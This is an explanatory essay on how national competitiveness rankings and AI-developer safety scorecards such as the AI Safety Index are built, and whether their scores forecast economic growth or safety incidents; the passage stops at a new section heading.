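# Do national competitiveness rankings predict economic performance, and can AI developer scorecards be trusted to predict anything?

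## How countries and AI developers are turned into rankings

A composite index combines many measurements, called indicators, into a single score, usually as a weighted average. Sorting the scores from high to low gives a ranking. Governments, investors and journalists have used such indices for decades to compare countries on things that no one statistic captures, such as how good a place is for business or how corrupt its officials are. More recently, nonprofits, universities and testing firms have begun to score AI developers in much the same way, on how safe their practices are, how much they disclose and how capable their models are.

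Readers often treat these rankings as forecasts. A fund that moves money from the country ranked fortieth to the one ranked tenth expects the second country to do better, and a ministry that prefers the AI developer with the better safety grade expects that developer to act more safely in the future. Whether these expectations are justified is an empirical question, but the answer depends a good deal on what went into the score.

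### From raw data to a place in the table

The World Economic Forum has published reports on national competitiveness since 1979. In 2004 it introduced the Global Competitiveness Index, whose construction is typical of such rankings and unusually well documented. The last full edition, the *Global Competitiveness Report 2019*, assessed 141 economies on 103 indicators and grouped the indicators into 12 "pillars", including institutions, infrastructure, health, skills, market size and innovation capability.

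The first step is choosing indicators, which depends on how competitiveness is defined. The Forum defined it as whatever determines a country's productivity. *Global Competitiveness and Economic Growth* (Kordalska and Olczyk, 2016) describes other scholars' definitions, such as a nation's ability to sell abroad, to earn, to adjust to outside change, or to attract mobile capital and people. Each definition calls for different data. Some of the Forum's indicators are hard data, such as inflation or the homicide rate. According to a summary by Georgia Tech (2023), 47 of the 103 come from a yearly survey of about 15,000 business executives, or roughly a hundred per economy. A typical question asks them to rate, from 1 to 7, how far organised crime imposes costs on businesses in their country.

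Percentages, years and survey answers cannot go straight into one average, so the next step is to put them on a common scale. Until 2017 the Forum converted hard data to the same 1-to-7 range as the survey, with what statisticians call a min-max formula:

score = 6 × (country value − sample minimum) / (sample maximum − sample minimum) + 1

The country with the lowest value on an indicator gets 1, the country with the highest gets 7, and the rest fall proportionally in between. For an indicator such as inflation, where a higher value is worse, the publisher must reverse the scale.

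The index then combines the rescaled scores in a weighted average. Suppose it covers three invented countries and three indicators: the share of people online, average years of schooling, and executives' trust in the courts, which is a survey answer and needs no conversion. Country B has 70 per cent of its people online, against a minimum of 30 and a maximum of 90, so its score on that indicator is 6 × 40/60 + 1 = 5. The table shows each raw value, its rescaled score, and each country's weighted average under two sets of weights.

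| Country | People online | Years of schooling | Trust in courts | Total at weights 60/20/20 | Total at weights 20/40/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% → 7 | 6 → 1 | 3 | 5.0 (1st) | 3.0 (3rd) |
| B | 70% → 5 | 9 → 4 | 4 | 4.6 (2nd) | 4.2 (2nd) |
| C | 30% → 1 | 12 → 7 | 5 | 3.0 (3rd) | 5.0 (1st) |

Both columns of totals use the same data, but the order of the countries is exactly reversed. Equal weights produce a third ranking, with B and C tied at 4.33 and A last at 3.67, so they aren't a neutral choice either. A weighted average also allows a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another, so Country C can come first with under a third of its people online.

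Rescaling can also change a country's score when nothing in that country has changed. Suppose a fourth country, D, joins the ranking, where nobody is online and schooling lies somewhere between 6 and 12 years. The minimum for the internet indicator falls from 30 to zero, so B's score on it rises from 5 to 5.67. B's total under the first set of weights then rises from 4.6 to 5.0, level with A.

Real rankings can be just as sensitive to weights when scores are close. The World Economic Forum's *Global Competitiveness Index 2017–2018 Rankings* (2017) put Switzerland first with 5.86 and the United States second with 5.85. At the time, the Forum averaged the pillars in three blocks. Tables from the World Economic Forum (2017) show Switzerland ahead on basic requirements, such as infrastructure and public health (6.39 to 5.54), and the United States ahead on "efficiency enhancers", such as higher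 education and financial markets (6.01 to 5.65). Moving two percentage points of weight from basic requirements to efficiency enhancers would have swapped the two countries.

The Forum also varied the weights with a country's stage of development, on the theory that poor economies compete on basics and rich ones on innovation. The weights on basic requirements, efficiency and innovation were 60, 35 and 5 per cent for the poorest economies and 20, 50 and 30 per cent for the richest. Tajikistan's published score was 4.14 using the poor-country weights, and would have been 3.87 using the rich-country weights. The economist Sanjaya Lall, whom Kordalska and Olczyk cite, called the index misleading because its weights were arbitrary and its indicators subjective. The choice of weights has a limited effect on the rankings, however, because other researchers have found that the pillars are highly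 correlated. If a country that does well on one pillar tends to do well on the rest, no reasonable weights will move it from the top of the table to the bottom, and the weights matter most for the order of countries with similar scores.

In 2018 the Forum rebuilt the index in what its head of research, Thierry Geiger, called "a complete overhaul of our previous methodologies" in an interview with the World Economic Forum (2018). It dropped the stages of development and took a plain average of the 12 pillars. It also replaced the rescaling formula. The version in the World Economic Forum's *Global Competitiveness Index 4.0 Methodology and Technical Notes* (2019) is:

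score = 100 × (country value − worst performance) / (frontier − worst performance)

The Forum set the two end points itself. The frontier might be a policy target, the best possible value, or a high percentile of the data. For survey questions the ends are always 1 and 7, so an average answer of 5.5 becomes 75. Values beyond either end count as 0 or 100. Because the end points are fixed, adding a country such as D no longer changes the other countries' scores. The method also works for indicators where lower is better, such as homicides. The frontier is then below the worst performance, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both negative and the score comes out correctly. However, the scores depend more on the publisher's judgement of where the ends should be, and a country already past the frontier gains nothing from further progress.

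The 2019 index gives its twelve pillars equal weight, but the weights of individual indicators vary widely. Healthy life expectancy is the only indicator in the health pillar, so it carries a twelfth of the total score. The homicide rate is one of four indicators in one of eight groups within the institutions pillar, so it carries 1/384. Life expectancy counts for 32 times as much as homicide because of how the Forum happened to group its data. The Forum also had to use judgement in estimating missing values to complete the calculation, and it left these estimates out of the country profiles that most readers see. The 2019 scores also mix data from different periods, including homicide figures from 2017 and a count of terrorist attacks from 2013 to 2017.

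### The national indices

The Forum has not published a full Global Competitiveness Index since 2019, but its nearest rival, the Lausanne business school IMD, still ranks countries, as it has for over 37 years. IMD (2026) covers 70 economies, with Singapore first, Hong Kong second and Switzerland third. IMD collects 341 indicators and uses 262 in the ranking, 170 from statistics and 92 from a survey of executives. The indicators fall into 20 groups, and each group counts for 5 per cent of the total, however many indicators it contains. Statistics make up two thirds of the weight and the survey one third.

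According to its *Standard Deviation Method*, IMD instead expresses each value as its distance from the average of all countries, in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries' values vary. One extreme country stretches this scale less than it stretches a min-max scale, where the highest and lowest values alone set the range.

Ranks alone don't show how far apart countries' scores are. In the 2026 table, the United Arab Emirates, Denmark and Ireland rank fifth to seventh with 94.09, 94.08 and 94.06 points, and the Netherlands ranks eighth with 90.13. The gap between fifth and sixth place is a hundredth of a point, while the gap between seventh and eighth is nearly four points.

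Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation based in Berlin, has published the Corruption Perceptions Index since 1995. It builds the index entirely from other bodies' ratings, which it converts to a common scale from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean) and averages. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) uses 13 sources to score 182 countries, from Denmark at 89 to Somalia and South Sudan at 9. Only scores from 2012 onwards are comparable from year to year. The sources reflect the views of experts and businesspeople about the public sector only. Transparency International points out that Switzerland (80) and Singapore (84) have faced scrutiny over the movement of dirty money across borders, which the index does not cover.

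The World Bank's Doing Business ranking ran from 2003 until 2021, when the Bank dropped it over altered data. The Bank's staff asked lawyers, accountants and officials what the rules required of a standard firm in a standard situation, such as how many days and procedures it took to register a company. The ranking therefore described how regulation applied to a hypothetical firm, while a real firm might wait longer or pay someone to shorten the wait.

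These indices are not fully independent of one another. For its 2018 edition, the World Economic Forum (2018) used the Corruption Perceptions Index as an indicator of institutions. It took its measures of land administration, conflict-of-interest rules and shareholder rights from the World Bank, with Doing Business as the reference for their method. Transparency International, in turn, includes both the World Economic Forum and the World Bank among its 13 sources. If a country does well on all of these indices, part of the agreement comes from the same data being counted more than once.

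### Grading AI developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, the best-known scorecard for the safety practices of AI companies. The first edition appeared in November 2024 and graded six companies. The fourth, the summer 2026 edition, came out in July. Its full report, *AI Safety Index* (2026), describes a four-step method, and only the early steps resemble the Forum's.

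The Institute began with 37 indicators, 35 of them kept from the previous edition. The two new ones concern how a company responds to serious safety incidents and how it governs military use of its models. The indicators fall into six domains:

- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities before release (6 indicators)
- current harms, including results on published safety tests (9)
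- safety frameworks, the documents in which companies state what risks they will tolerate and what they will do about them (4)
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human ability (4)
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers (4)
- information sharing (10)

The Institute then chose the companies, mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard of model ability, on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether a company was still investing in advanced models, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It selected Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment. Because the index includes only companies at or near the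 front in capability, plus one or two kept for other reasons, it cannot be used to compare them with the many smaller developers whose practices may be better or far worse.

Staff gathered company documents, research papers, test results and press reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Five of the nine replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Staff sorted the evidence into a set of grading sheets for each domain. They added notes on Chinese regulation, the European code of practice and American state laws so that reviewers could see what obligations a company already faced.

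The method differs from the national indices in its grading. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, read the sheets and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. The sheets described an absolute standard for each grade, so reviewers were not simply ranking the companies. The Institute converts the letters to numbers as American universities do, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade. No company's overall grade exceeded a C+.

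Reviewers rescale and weight the evidence by judgement rather than with a min-max formula, and only the last two averages are arithmetic. A reviewer can notice that nothing enforces an impressive policy document, which a formula would miss. But because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot make two checks that they can make on the Global Competitiveness Index. They cannot rerun the scores with other weights, as with countries A, B and C above, or see whether the seven experts broadly agreed or whether a C is an average of Bs and Ds. With so few graders, and fewer still in some domains, one severe or lenient reviewer could move a company's score noticeably.

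Indicators can have implicit weights even where the Institute set none. The six domains count equally, so the four existential safety indicators together count as much as the ten information sharing indicators.

The Institute acknowledges other limits. It relies mainly on what companies make public, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. It cannot directly observe some important matters, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft. It regards the safety tests in the current harms domain as a minimum, and one of its own reviewers called that domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". It also sees a tension between giving experts discretion and keeping them consistent.

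Reliance on disclosure is probably the most serious of these limits if the grade is used as a forecast. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the total, and one of its indicators is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. Disclosure also affects scores in other domains, since reviewers can hardly give credit for tests that a company never described. Two developers with identical safeguards could therefore get very different grades. Openness may itself be a sign of care, but in the index this is an assumption rather than a finding.

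Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 and again in May 2024. A developer's score is the number of "yes" answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, from training data to the uses of the finished model. This score is far easier to check than a panel's grade, but it measures disclosure, not safety.

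SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. It assesses how companies identify risks, how they turn vague tolerances into measurable thresholds, what they do when a model crosses a threshold, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own safety frameworks domain but left the scoring to its panel, so here too agreement between the two scorecards is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had chosen their indicators and gathered their evidence separately.

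The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a capability index that ranks AI models, whereas the other three scorecards rate companies. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests in areas such as reasoning, science and programming, independently of the models' makers, and averages the results. The tasks have checkable answers, so opinion affects the ranking mainly through the choice of tests and their weights.

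### What "predicts" can mean

People who say an index predicts performance may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The least demanding claim is that the score matches present levels. All of the top fourteen economies in IMD's 2026 ranking except China have an income per head above 20,000 dollars, so a plot of score against income would slope clearly upwards. This shows that the index bears some relation to prosperity but little more, partly because the publishers include present performance in the score. Economic performance supplies five of IMD's 20 groups, and so a quarter of the weight, and the market size pillar of the Global Competitiveness Index is the logarithm of a country's output plus its imports. The AI Safety Index now includes a company's record of serious incidents among its indicators, so a match between bad records and bad grades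 would reflect how the Institute built the index.

A stronger claim is that the score predicts later change. Researchers can test this by comparing one year's score with growth, or incidents, in the following years. Statisticians call a good match predictive validity. Kordalska and Olczyk quote the Forum's own claim that "a more competitive economy is one that likely grows faster over time". A score that matches present levels may not predict growth, since a rich, well-run country may grow slowly because it has little catching up to do. For the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, only incidents after 3 June 2026 can test a forecast, since the reviewers may have known about earlier ones.

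The most demanding claim, and the one that matters to somebody deciding whether to consult an index at all, is that the score forecasts better than simple facts that anyone can look up. For countries the obvious fact is present income. A basic way to set up the comparison is an equation of the form:

later growth = a + b × score + c × present income + error

Once income is in the equation, b measures the score's added predictive power. If the score adds nothing beyond income, b will be close to zero, even if the score alone correlated well with growth. Kordalska and Olczyk use a related method, the Granger causality test, named after the economist Clive Granger. It tests whether past values of one series, such as the index, improve a forecast of another, such as growth, beyond what the second series' own past values provide. Despite the test's name, a positive result shows that one series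 helps forecast the other but doesn't establish what causes what.

An equation can also fit the past by luck, especially with a hundred indicators to choose from and fewer than 150 countries. To guard against this, researchers can run an out-of-sample test. They estimate the equation on one set of years, use it to forecast other years, and compare its errors with those of the same equation without the score.

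For AI developers, the baseline predictor is exposure, meaning how much opportunity for incidents the use, abilities and permissions of a company's models create. A company whose models write code and handle email for hundreds of millions of people will probably appear in more incident reports than one with a few thousand customers, regardless of how good its safeguards are. A safety grade adds predictive power only if it improves on a forecast that already accounts for exposure.

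## Three views of what a ranking is good for

People who argue about rankings often disagree about what a ranking should do. The World Economic Forum and the economists who worked with it believed that their index measured the causes of prosperity and could therefore forecast growth. Their critics think such an index mostly reflects how rich a country already is and what executives think of that country. Some political scientists set aside what a ranking measures or predicts and treat publishing it as a way to pressure governments, which succeeds if those governments reform. Each view has a counterpart in the debate about AI scorecards, although the scorecards' publishers have claimed much less than the Forum did.

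### Rankings as forecasts

The World Economic Forum expects more competitive economies to grow faster. Cann (2017), in *The Global Competitiveness Report*, lists institutions and policies among the things that set a country's productivity. The Forum's *It matters how competitive your country is. Here are three reasons why* argues that more productive countries offer better returns, both to companies choosing where to build and to governments spending on roads and schools. Higher returns draw in more investment, which raises output. An older edition of the Forum's report, quoted by Kordalska and Olczyk, claimed that the index could "determine the aggregate growth rates of an economy".

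The Forum used growth accounting to decide what belonged in the index. This method splits a country's growth into a part from more labour, a part from more capital, and a remainder called total factor productivity, which reflects how well the country uses its labour and capital. *Drivers of Long-Run Prosperity* (Sala-i-Martín, Crotti and colleagues, 2015), a chapter of the Forum's own report, cites research since the 1950s showing that extra capital alone cannot explain why some countries are so much richer than others. The chapter treats total factor productivity as the main source of long-run growth, and the Forum designed the index to measure whatever drives that productivity.

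The argument predicts that if two countries have the same income per head, the one with better courts, schools and ports should grow faster. India could still outgrow Switzerland, because poor countries can grow quickly by adopting technology that rich countries already use, which economists call the catch-up effect. In 2019 the World Economic Forum reported that its index explained 81 per cent of the differences in income between countries, and 70 per cent of the differences in long-term growth after allowing for catch-up. These figures show a good fit to past data but do not test a forecast, because the Forum introduced this version of the index in 2018, the year of the study behind them, when the growth had already happened.

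Two academics did much to shape what the Forum measured. Michael Porter, a Harvard professor who came from the study of business strategy, asked in a 1990 book why firms from particular countries lead particular industries. Standard trade theory looks for the answer in what a country has plenty of, such as cheap labour. Porter thought that firms create many of their advantages themselves, by improving their products and methods, and that conditions at home make this easier or harder. He grouped those conditions into a "diamond":

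- the supply of skills, infrastructure and other inputs
- the demands of local customers
- the presence of good suppliers and related industries
- the way local firms organise themselves and compete with one another

If Porter was right, an index can assess a country's prospects by measuring the corners of the diamond. Its compilers must then ask about things that official statistics don't cover, such as how sophisticated companies' strategies are.

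In 2000 the Forum published two rankings. The Current Competitiveness Index followed Porter's approach and was meant to explain present income per head. The Growth Competitiveness Index, the work of the economist Jeffrey Sachs, was meant to measure what would raise income in future. A country could do well on one and poorly on the other. *Comparing National Competitive Performance* (Lall, 2001) reproduces a table in which Ireland came 5th for growth and 22nd for current competitiveness.

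Xavier Sala-i-Martín, an economist at Columbia University, then worked with the Forum on the Global Competitiveness Index. He favours a composite index because economists have found dozens of things that affect productivity. He thinks it is a mistake to look for the one that matters most, since all of them can matter at once and a country can fail on any of them. Sala-i-Martín and colleagues give reasons for each pillar. They argue, for instance, that corruption works like a tax on investment and draws talented people into chasing favours. It also reduces state revenue, steers public money towards projects that offer the best bribes, and worsens roads and services because the wrong firms win the contracts.

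The same chapter gives a good reason to survey executives. Sala-i-Martín and colleagues cite a study of 66 countries between 1980 and 1998, in which Feld and Voigt found that economies grew faster where judges were independent in practice, while independence on paper made no such difference. Legal guarantees are easy to look up, but it is much harder to find out whether a court will rule against a minister's cousin. People who do business in the country may know. Their answers are subjective, but they may be the only available measure of how independent judges are in practice.

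The equivalent argument for AI developers would be that good safety practices lead to good outcomes, so a company with more of them now should have fewer serious incidents later. Many of the indicators in the AI Safety Index fit this reasoning. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, should reveal flaws before criminals use them, and a protected whistleblowing channel should let staff raise a problem before a release. The Future of Life Institute presents the index as an outside judgement of "how responsibly" the leading companies build and release their most advanced models. It does not draw the Forum's conclusion, and its statement of purpose contains no claim that the index forecasts incidents.

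The causal argument is also weaker for companies than for countries. The Forum could cite decades of research on growth for its pillars, while many of the practices that the Institute grades are only a few years old. Courts and school systems usually take years to improve or decay, so a country's score still describes them fairly well three years later, but companies can change their practices quickly. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. A grade that gave credit for such a pledge would have counted it as a cause of safety, even though the company weakened or dropped it before it could have any effect.

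### Rankings as records of wealth and opinion

In the best-known attack on national competitiveness, *Competitiveness*, the economist Paul Krugman (1994) objected to the belief that the United States and Japan compete in the way that Coca-Cola competes with Pepsi. Calling a company uncompetitive has a clear meaning because a company that cannot pay its workers and suppliers goes out of business, but countries do not go out of business. The trade balance cannot serve as a country's bottom line either. Mexico ran large trade surpluses during its debt crisis in the 1980s because foreigners would no longer lend to it, and deficits after 1990 because they had regained confidence, but nobody would say that it was more competitive during the crisis.

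Countries also buy from each other far more than rival companies do. Coca-Cola's workers buy hardly any Pepsi, but Europe and the United States are among each other's main customers and suppliers. Growth in Europe therefore gives American firms a larger market and American consumers better goods. When Krugman wrote, exports were only about 10 per cent of American output, while General Motors sold nearly everything it made to people who did not work there.

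Krugman accepted that trade could in principle make a country poorer. If a country had to keep cutting its export prices to sell abroad, its people might produce more each year and still be able to buy less. He tested this for the United States by comparing growth in output per hour with growth in what that output could buy, valuing exports by the imports they would pay for. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85 per cent a year and purchasing power by 1.87 per cent. From 1973 to 1990, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65 per cent. Slower productivity growth at home accounted for 91 per cent of the sharp slowdown in the growth of living standards. Krugman reported similar results for Europe and Japan, and concluded that competitiveness was either a mistaken idea or "a poetic way of saying productivity".

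The Forum now says that competitiveness is about productivity, which is roughly the meaning Krugman offered as a joke. It adds that all countries can improve at once and that the ranking is not a football league table. This answers the charge that the index treats trade as a contest. But if competitiveness is simply productivity, a country's rank matters little for its living standards. A country that improves its courts is better off even if ten others improve theirs more and it drops ten places.

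ITIF (2011), an American think tank that studies innovation policy, disagreed with Krugman. It argued that nations do compete and that a country that refuses to believe it is in a race will lose. It based this partly on its own ranking of innovation competitiveness, in which the United States came last of 40 countries and regions for progress over the previous decade. But this result supports ITIF's argument only for readers who already believe that the ranking measures a race between nations.

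*Competitiveness in the age of geopolitics* (Raza and Maukner, 2026) offers a better reason why the idea has lasted. From about 1990 money could move freely across borders, and governments did compete for investment, which put pressure on taxes, wages and welfare spending. A firm with one factory to build cares which country is best, so a ranking may be useful to an investor even if it means little for living standards. In *Politicians Strive for Competitiveness*, Fletcher (2025), an economist at the International Monetary Fund, mostly sides with Krugman but makes an exception for small, specialised countries. A country that depends on exporting one kind of robot suffers real damage if foreign advances make that robot obsolete. Large, diversified economies such as the United States, China and the European Union usually face only modest effects of this kind.

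Sanjaya Lall, a development economist at Oxford, criticised the indices themselves in 2001. The Forum introduced the Global Competitiveness Index three years later, so he was writing about its immediate predecessors. He disagreed with Krugman on the main point, arguing that where markets fail, for instance because the first firms to master a technology keep their lead, countries can gain at each other's expense and governments can have good reasons to act. Lall therefore thought a good competitiveness index would be useful, but complained that the Forum and IMD had not built one. He argued that only market failures could make competitiveness a separate subject from growth, and that neither publisher mentioned them.

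Much of Lall's critique concerns theory. A publisher has to define good performance before it can say what causes it. IMD held that no figure for output or productivity could sum up competitiveness, which left readers to take its model "entirely on faith". The Forum chose income per head, but that includes income from housing, restaurants and much else that never faces foreign competition. Lall compared this with calling Compaq more competitive than Hilton Hotels because it is growing faster, a statement that has a meaning but does not help a computer maker trying to outsell Dell. By choosing income as its outcome, the Forum was doing growth economics and had to do it at least as well as economists did. Lall did not think highly of the economists' record either, citing a review that found they understood the causes of growth rather poorly. But they at least tried to isolate a few causes and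 test them, while the makers of indices added up everything that seemed relevant and offered policy advice without checking how such advice had worked before.

He also found that the data did not match the theory. The Forum's report for 2000 explained income with the equation y = Ak, where y is income per head, k is capital per head and A is the level of technology. It defined capital broadly, to include skills, laws and trust. An index built on that equation would need to measure how much of each kind of capital a country had. None of the 64 variables in the Current Competitiveness Index did so, although economists had published estimates of physical and human capital. The Forum measured a nation's skills by asking executives whether the public schools were of high quality and whether first-class business schools were available. For infrastructure, it used executives' ratings of extent and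 efficiency rather than counts of roads or railways.

In Lall's view, Porter's diamond did not solve the problem because it explained why industries had succeeded where they did without predicting where they would succeed next. Its categories were so broad that almost any success would fit them. This is a serious objection to a forecasting index, since a theory compatible with every outcome gives no reason to expect one over another.

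Later critics made similar points about the Global Competitiveness Index itself. According to Kordalska and Olczyk, Berger and Bristow (2009) argued that the Forum lacked a good theoretical basis for its choice of variables. With over a hundred indicators and no theory strict enough to exclude any, a publisher can easily end up collecting things that rich countries can afford, such as good ports, long schooling and fast internet connections. A score built from these will follow income closely whether or not they caused it. Surveying executives for their opinions may make the problem worse. An executive whose sales have doubled will probably rate courts and schools more favourably, and growth would then raise the score instead of the other way round. Kordalska and Olczyk thought this possible enough to test for causation in both directions.

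The sceptics claim that a reader who already knows a country's income and has read the newspapers learns little more from its rank. The score can still be accurate. Singapore, for example, may well have excellent institutions as well as high incomes.

General capability is the closest AI counterpart to national income. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites earlier research that found models' scores on safety benchmarks rise and fall with their scores on tests of general ability. A safety score may therefore partly reflect how capable a model is, much as a competitiveness score may reflect how rich a country is. Gringras tested six leading models in several set-ups and concluded that "a single composite number for safety is not enough to inform deployment decisions". That conclusion is about test scores for models, not report cards for companies, but four sets of safety benchmarks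 are among the nine indicators in the AI Safety Index's current harms domain. The Institute's reviewers share some of this doubt, and one described passing such tests as "basic functionality".

An AI scorecard might also merely record what companies say about themselves. The Institute found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Yet stated commitments contribute to the grades. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have published no safety framework, but they received some credit in that domain for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic.

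### Rankings as pressure

A ranking may be useful even if it predicts nothing. Lall noticed that governments used good rankings to attract foreign investment, and that critics used poor ones "to berate policy makers". In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons argue that publishing comparative scores is a way of exercising power over governments, and that it has become more attractive as force and sanctions have become more costly and information cheaper to collect.

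Their explanation begins with the fact that people behave differently when they know they are being watched. A government also learns from regular monitoring which tasks others consider important. Numbers add to the pressure, because few people will read a long report on each of 150 countries, but anyone can scan a column of figures and find their own country below its neighbour. The average soon becomes a standard that governments feel they should meet. Blacklists and watch lists add even more pressure, because they clearly separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct and because people pay special attention to bad news about others.

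Kelley and Simmons then describe how the pressure reaches people who can change policy. One route is domestic publicity. A bad ranking gives campaigners, businesses and opposition politicians something to organise around, and ministers may act early to avoid the headlines. Another is the reputation of particular officials. A low score for environmental policy embarrasses the environment minister personally, and the minister may want a change in place before the next round of scoring. This can work even if the publisher has no money or force behind it, provided the official cares what the publisher thinks.

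The remaining route is through investors and other outsiders. Credit rating agencies control little money, but a downgrade can lead investors to sell a country's bonds quickly. Foreign governments can also reward or penalise countries based on indexes they didn't produce. For example, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, selects countries using 17 indicators from other bodies. The main route varies by topic. Kelley and Simmons expect money laundering blacklists to work mainly through markets, and human trafficking ratings mainly through local campaigners.

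How much pressure a ranking exerts depends on who publishes it. Kelley and Simmons suggest that a competitiveness index carries more weight coming from Switzerland than it would from Russia, because people find the Swiss credible on this subject, even though Switzerland has no great power to coerce anyone. *The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (Kelley and Simmons, 2019) puts most emphasis on repetition, since a yearly comparison keeps a government worried about its reputation. Kelley calls the practice "scorecard diplomacy", and Duke Sanford, the public policy school where she works, quotes her and Simmons on "the itchy feeling they create of being socially watched, judged". Kelley adds that a scorecard goes further than shaming, because it also shows a country how it could score better next time.

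On this view, an index succeeds if it leads governments to reform, and its forecasting accuracy hardly matters. Kelley and Simmons say that rankings can be powerful tools "even if not fully scientific", and they report that countries were more likely to make human trafficking a crime once the United States had included them in its annual report on the subject. A ranking that puts effective pressure on governments may even be a poor forecast. Suppose the governments of the ten lowest countries on a corruption index are embarrassed into cleaning up their customs services. Five years later, the low scores will look like bad predictions because the governments acted on them.

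Kelley and Simmons partly acknowledge a weakness in this argument. Officials become skilled at finding out what will raise their score, which may not be what solves the problem. A government can, for example, pass a law against trafficking and never enforce it. If the indicators only loosely reflect what matters, pressure to improve them misdirects effort. Accuracy therefore matters to this view too, because the easiest way to raise a score has to be a real improvement, even if the score doesn't predict the future.

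Much of what the Future of Life Institute does fits Kelley and Simmons's description. It publishes its index about twice a year and keeps most of the indicators the same, so readers can see which companies have risen or fallen. It uses school grades, which need no explanation, and says it writes for both specialists and general audiences. It also tells each company how to improve. In the summer 2026 edition, it advises OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and Mistral to publish a safety framework. The Institute presents the index as a response to demands for "external verification rather than self-attestation", and invites regulators to help make it "more actionable for real-world governance needs".

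It is less clear whether the Institute has enough standing to exert this kind of pressure. It cannot withhold aid or block a product, so it depends on executives, customers, investors and governments caring about the grades. Four of the nine companies did not answer its latest survey, including xAI, which had answered the previous one. A company that expects a poor grade whatever it says may decide that cooperating isn't worth the trouble. Under Kelley and Simmons's theory, the grades would have little effect on such a company unless customers or regulators also applied pressure.

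### What the evidence would have to show

People can hold more than one of these views. The Forum, which calls its index a compass for policymakers, clearly hoped to influence governments as well as forecast growth. But the views lead to different factual predictions.

The most direct disagreement is over whether a competitiveness score forecasts growth among countries with similar incomes, as the Forum's argument requires. If the sceptics are right, the score should add little to a growth forecast once income is known, and past growth should predict the score at least as well as the score predicts future growth. The same disagreement extends to questions about other indices, such as whether corruption scores match later research on actual corruption, and whether countries that scored well on pandemic preparedness had fewer deaths when one came.

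A change in rank may reflect a real change in the country or only noise in the data. The difference matters as much when rankings are used to put pressure on governments as when they are used to forecast. A minister who loses office over a fall of six places has been treated unjustly if the fall came from a revised survey sample.

For the forecasting view to hold for AI developers, safety grades would have to predict incidents after adjusting for exposure, and capability indices would have to predict how well models perform on work outside the test. The case for rankings as pressure depends on how governments responded when money and prestige were tied to their scores, and especially on how much of the improvement was real. If companies, customers and regulators come to rely on AI scorecards in the same way, it also matters where that reliance fails and whether a developer can raise its grade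 without making its systems safer.

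## Does a competitiveness score forecast growth?

Countries with high competitiveness scores are mostly rich, but that correlation reflects past growth. It doesn't show whether the scores predict future growth, which is what an investor wants to know.

In *New evidence of competitiveness based on the global competitiveness index*, Nogueira and Madaleno (2021) related income per head from 2007 to 2017 to scores on the 12 pillars for the 50 countries that the Forum ranked highest. Their equation accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in income, but it gave each country its own constant, which absorbs every lasting difference between, say, Luxembourg and India. Incomes change slowly, so almost any equation with such constants will fit them well.

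When another version of the equation included the previous year's income, most of the pillars' apparent effects disappeared. Institutions, infrastructure and innovation were still positively linked to income. The labour market, market size and business sophistication were negatively linked to it, although the Forum counts all three as strengths. Nogueira and Madaleno suspect that the Forum measures these pillars badly. Both versions used pillar scores from the same year as the income, so neither was a forecast.

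### Convergence and the growth regression

A proper test regresses later growth on both the score and current income. The regression has to include income because poor countries tend to grow faster than rich ones that are otherwise similar, which is called the catch-up effect, or convergence. Convergence appears as a negative coefficient on income.

Leaving income out of the analysis can make a good score look useless. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity*, a book by Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues at Harvard and MIT (2011, updated 2013), illustrates this with data on growth in over 100 countries from 1978 to 2008. In a regression that included income but no measure of what a country could produce, the coefficient on income was −0.001, too small to distinguish from zero, which means that poor countries as a group were not catching up.

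When they added their own Economic Complexity Index, which measures a country's productive knowledge, the coefficient on income became −0.011. If two countries were equally complex, one with half the other's income grew about 0.76 percentage points faster each year. At the same income, a country one standard deviation higher on the index grew 1.9 points faster.

These two effects partly offset each other, because complex economies are usually rich. Suppose one country is a standard deviation more complex than another and also four times as rich. It gains 1.9 points of growth from its complexity and loses about 1.5 points to convergence, so it grows only 0.4 points faster. A simple plot of growth against complexity would show very little relationship, even though the index contains a good deal of information about growth. The same could be true of a competitiveness score, so a weak correlation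 with growth does not by itself show that the score is useless for forecasting.

Convergence also appears in more recent data. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025), which uses a related measure of complexity, finds that richer countries grew more slowly from 2006 to 2023 after allowing for investment, exports and population.

### The Forum's and IMD's scores against later growth

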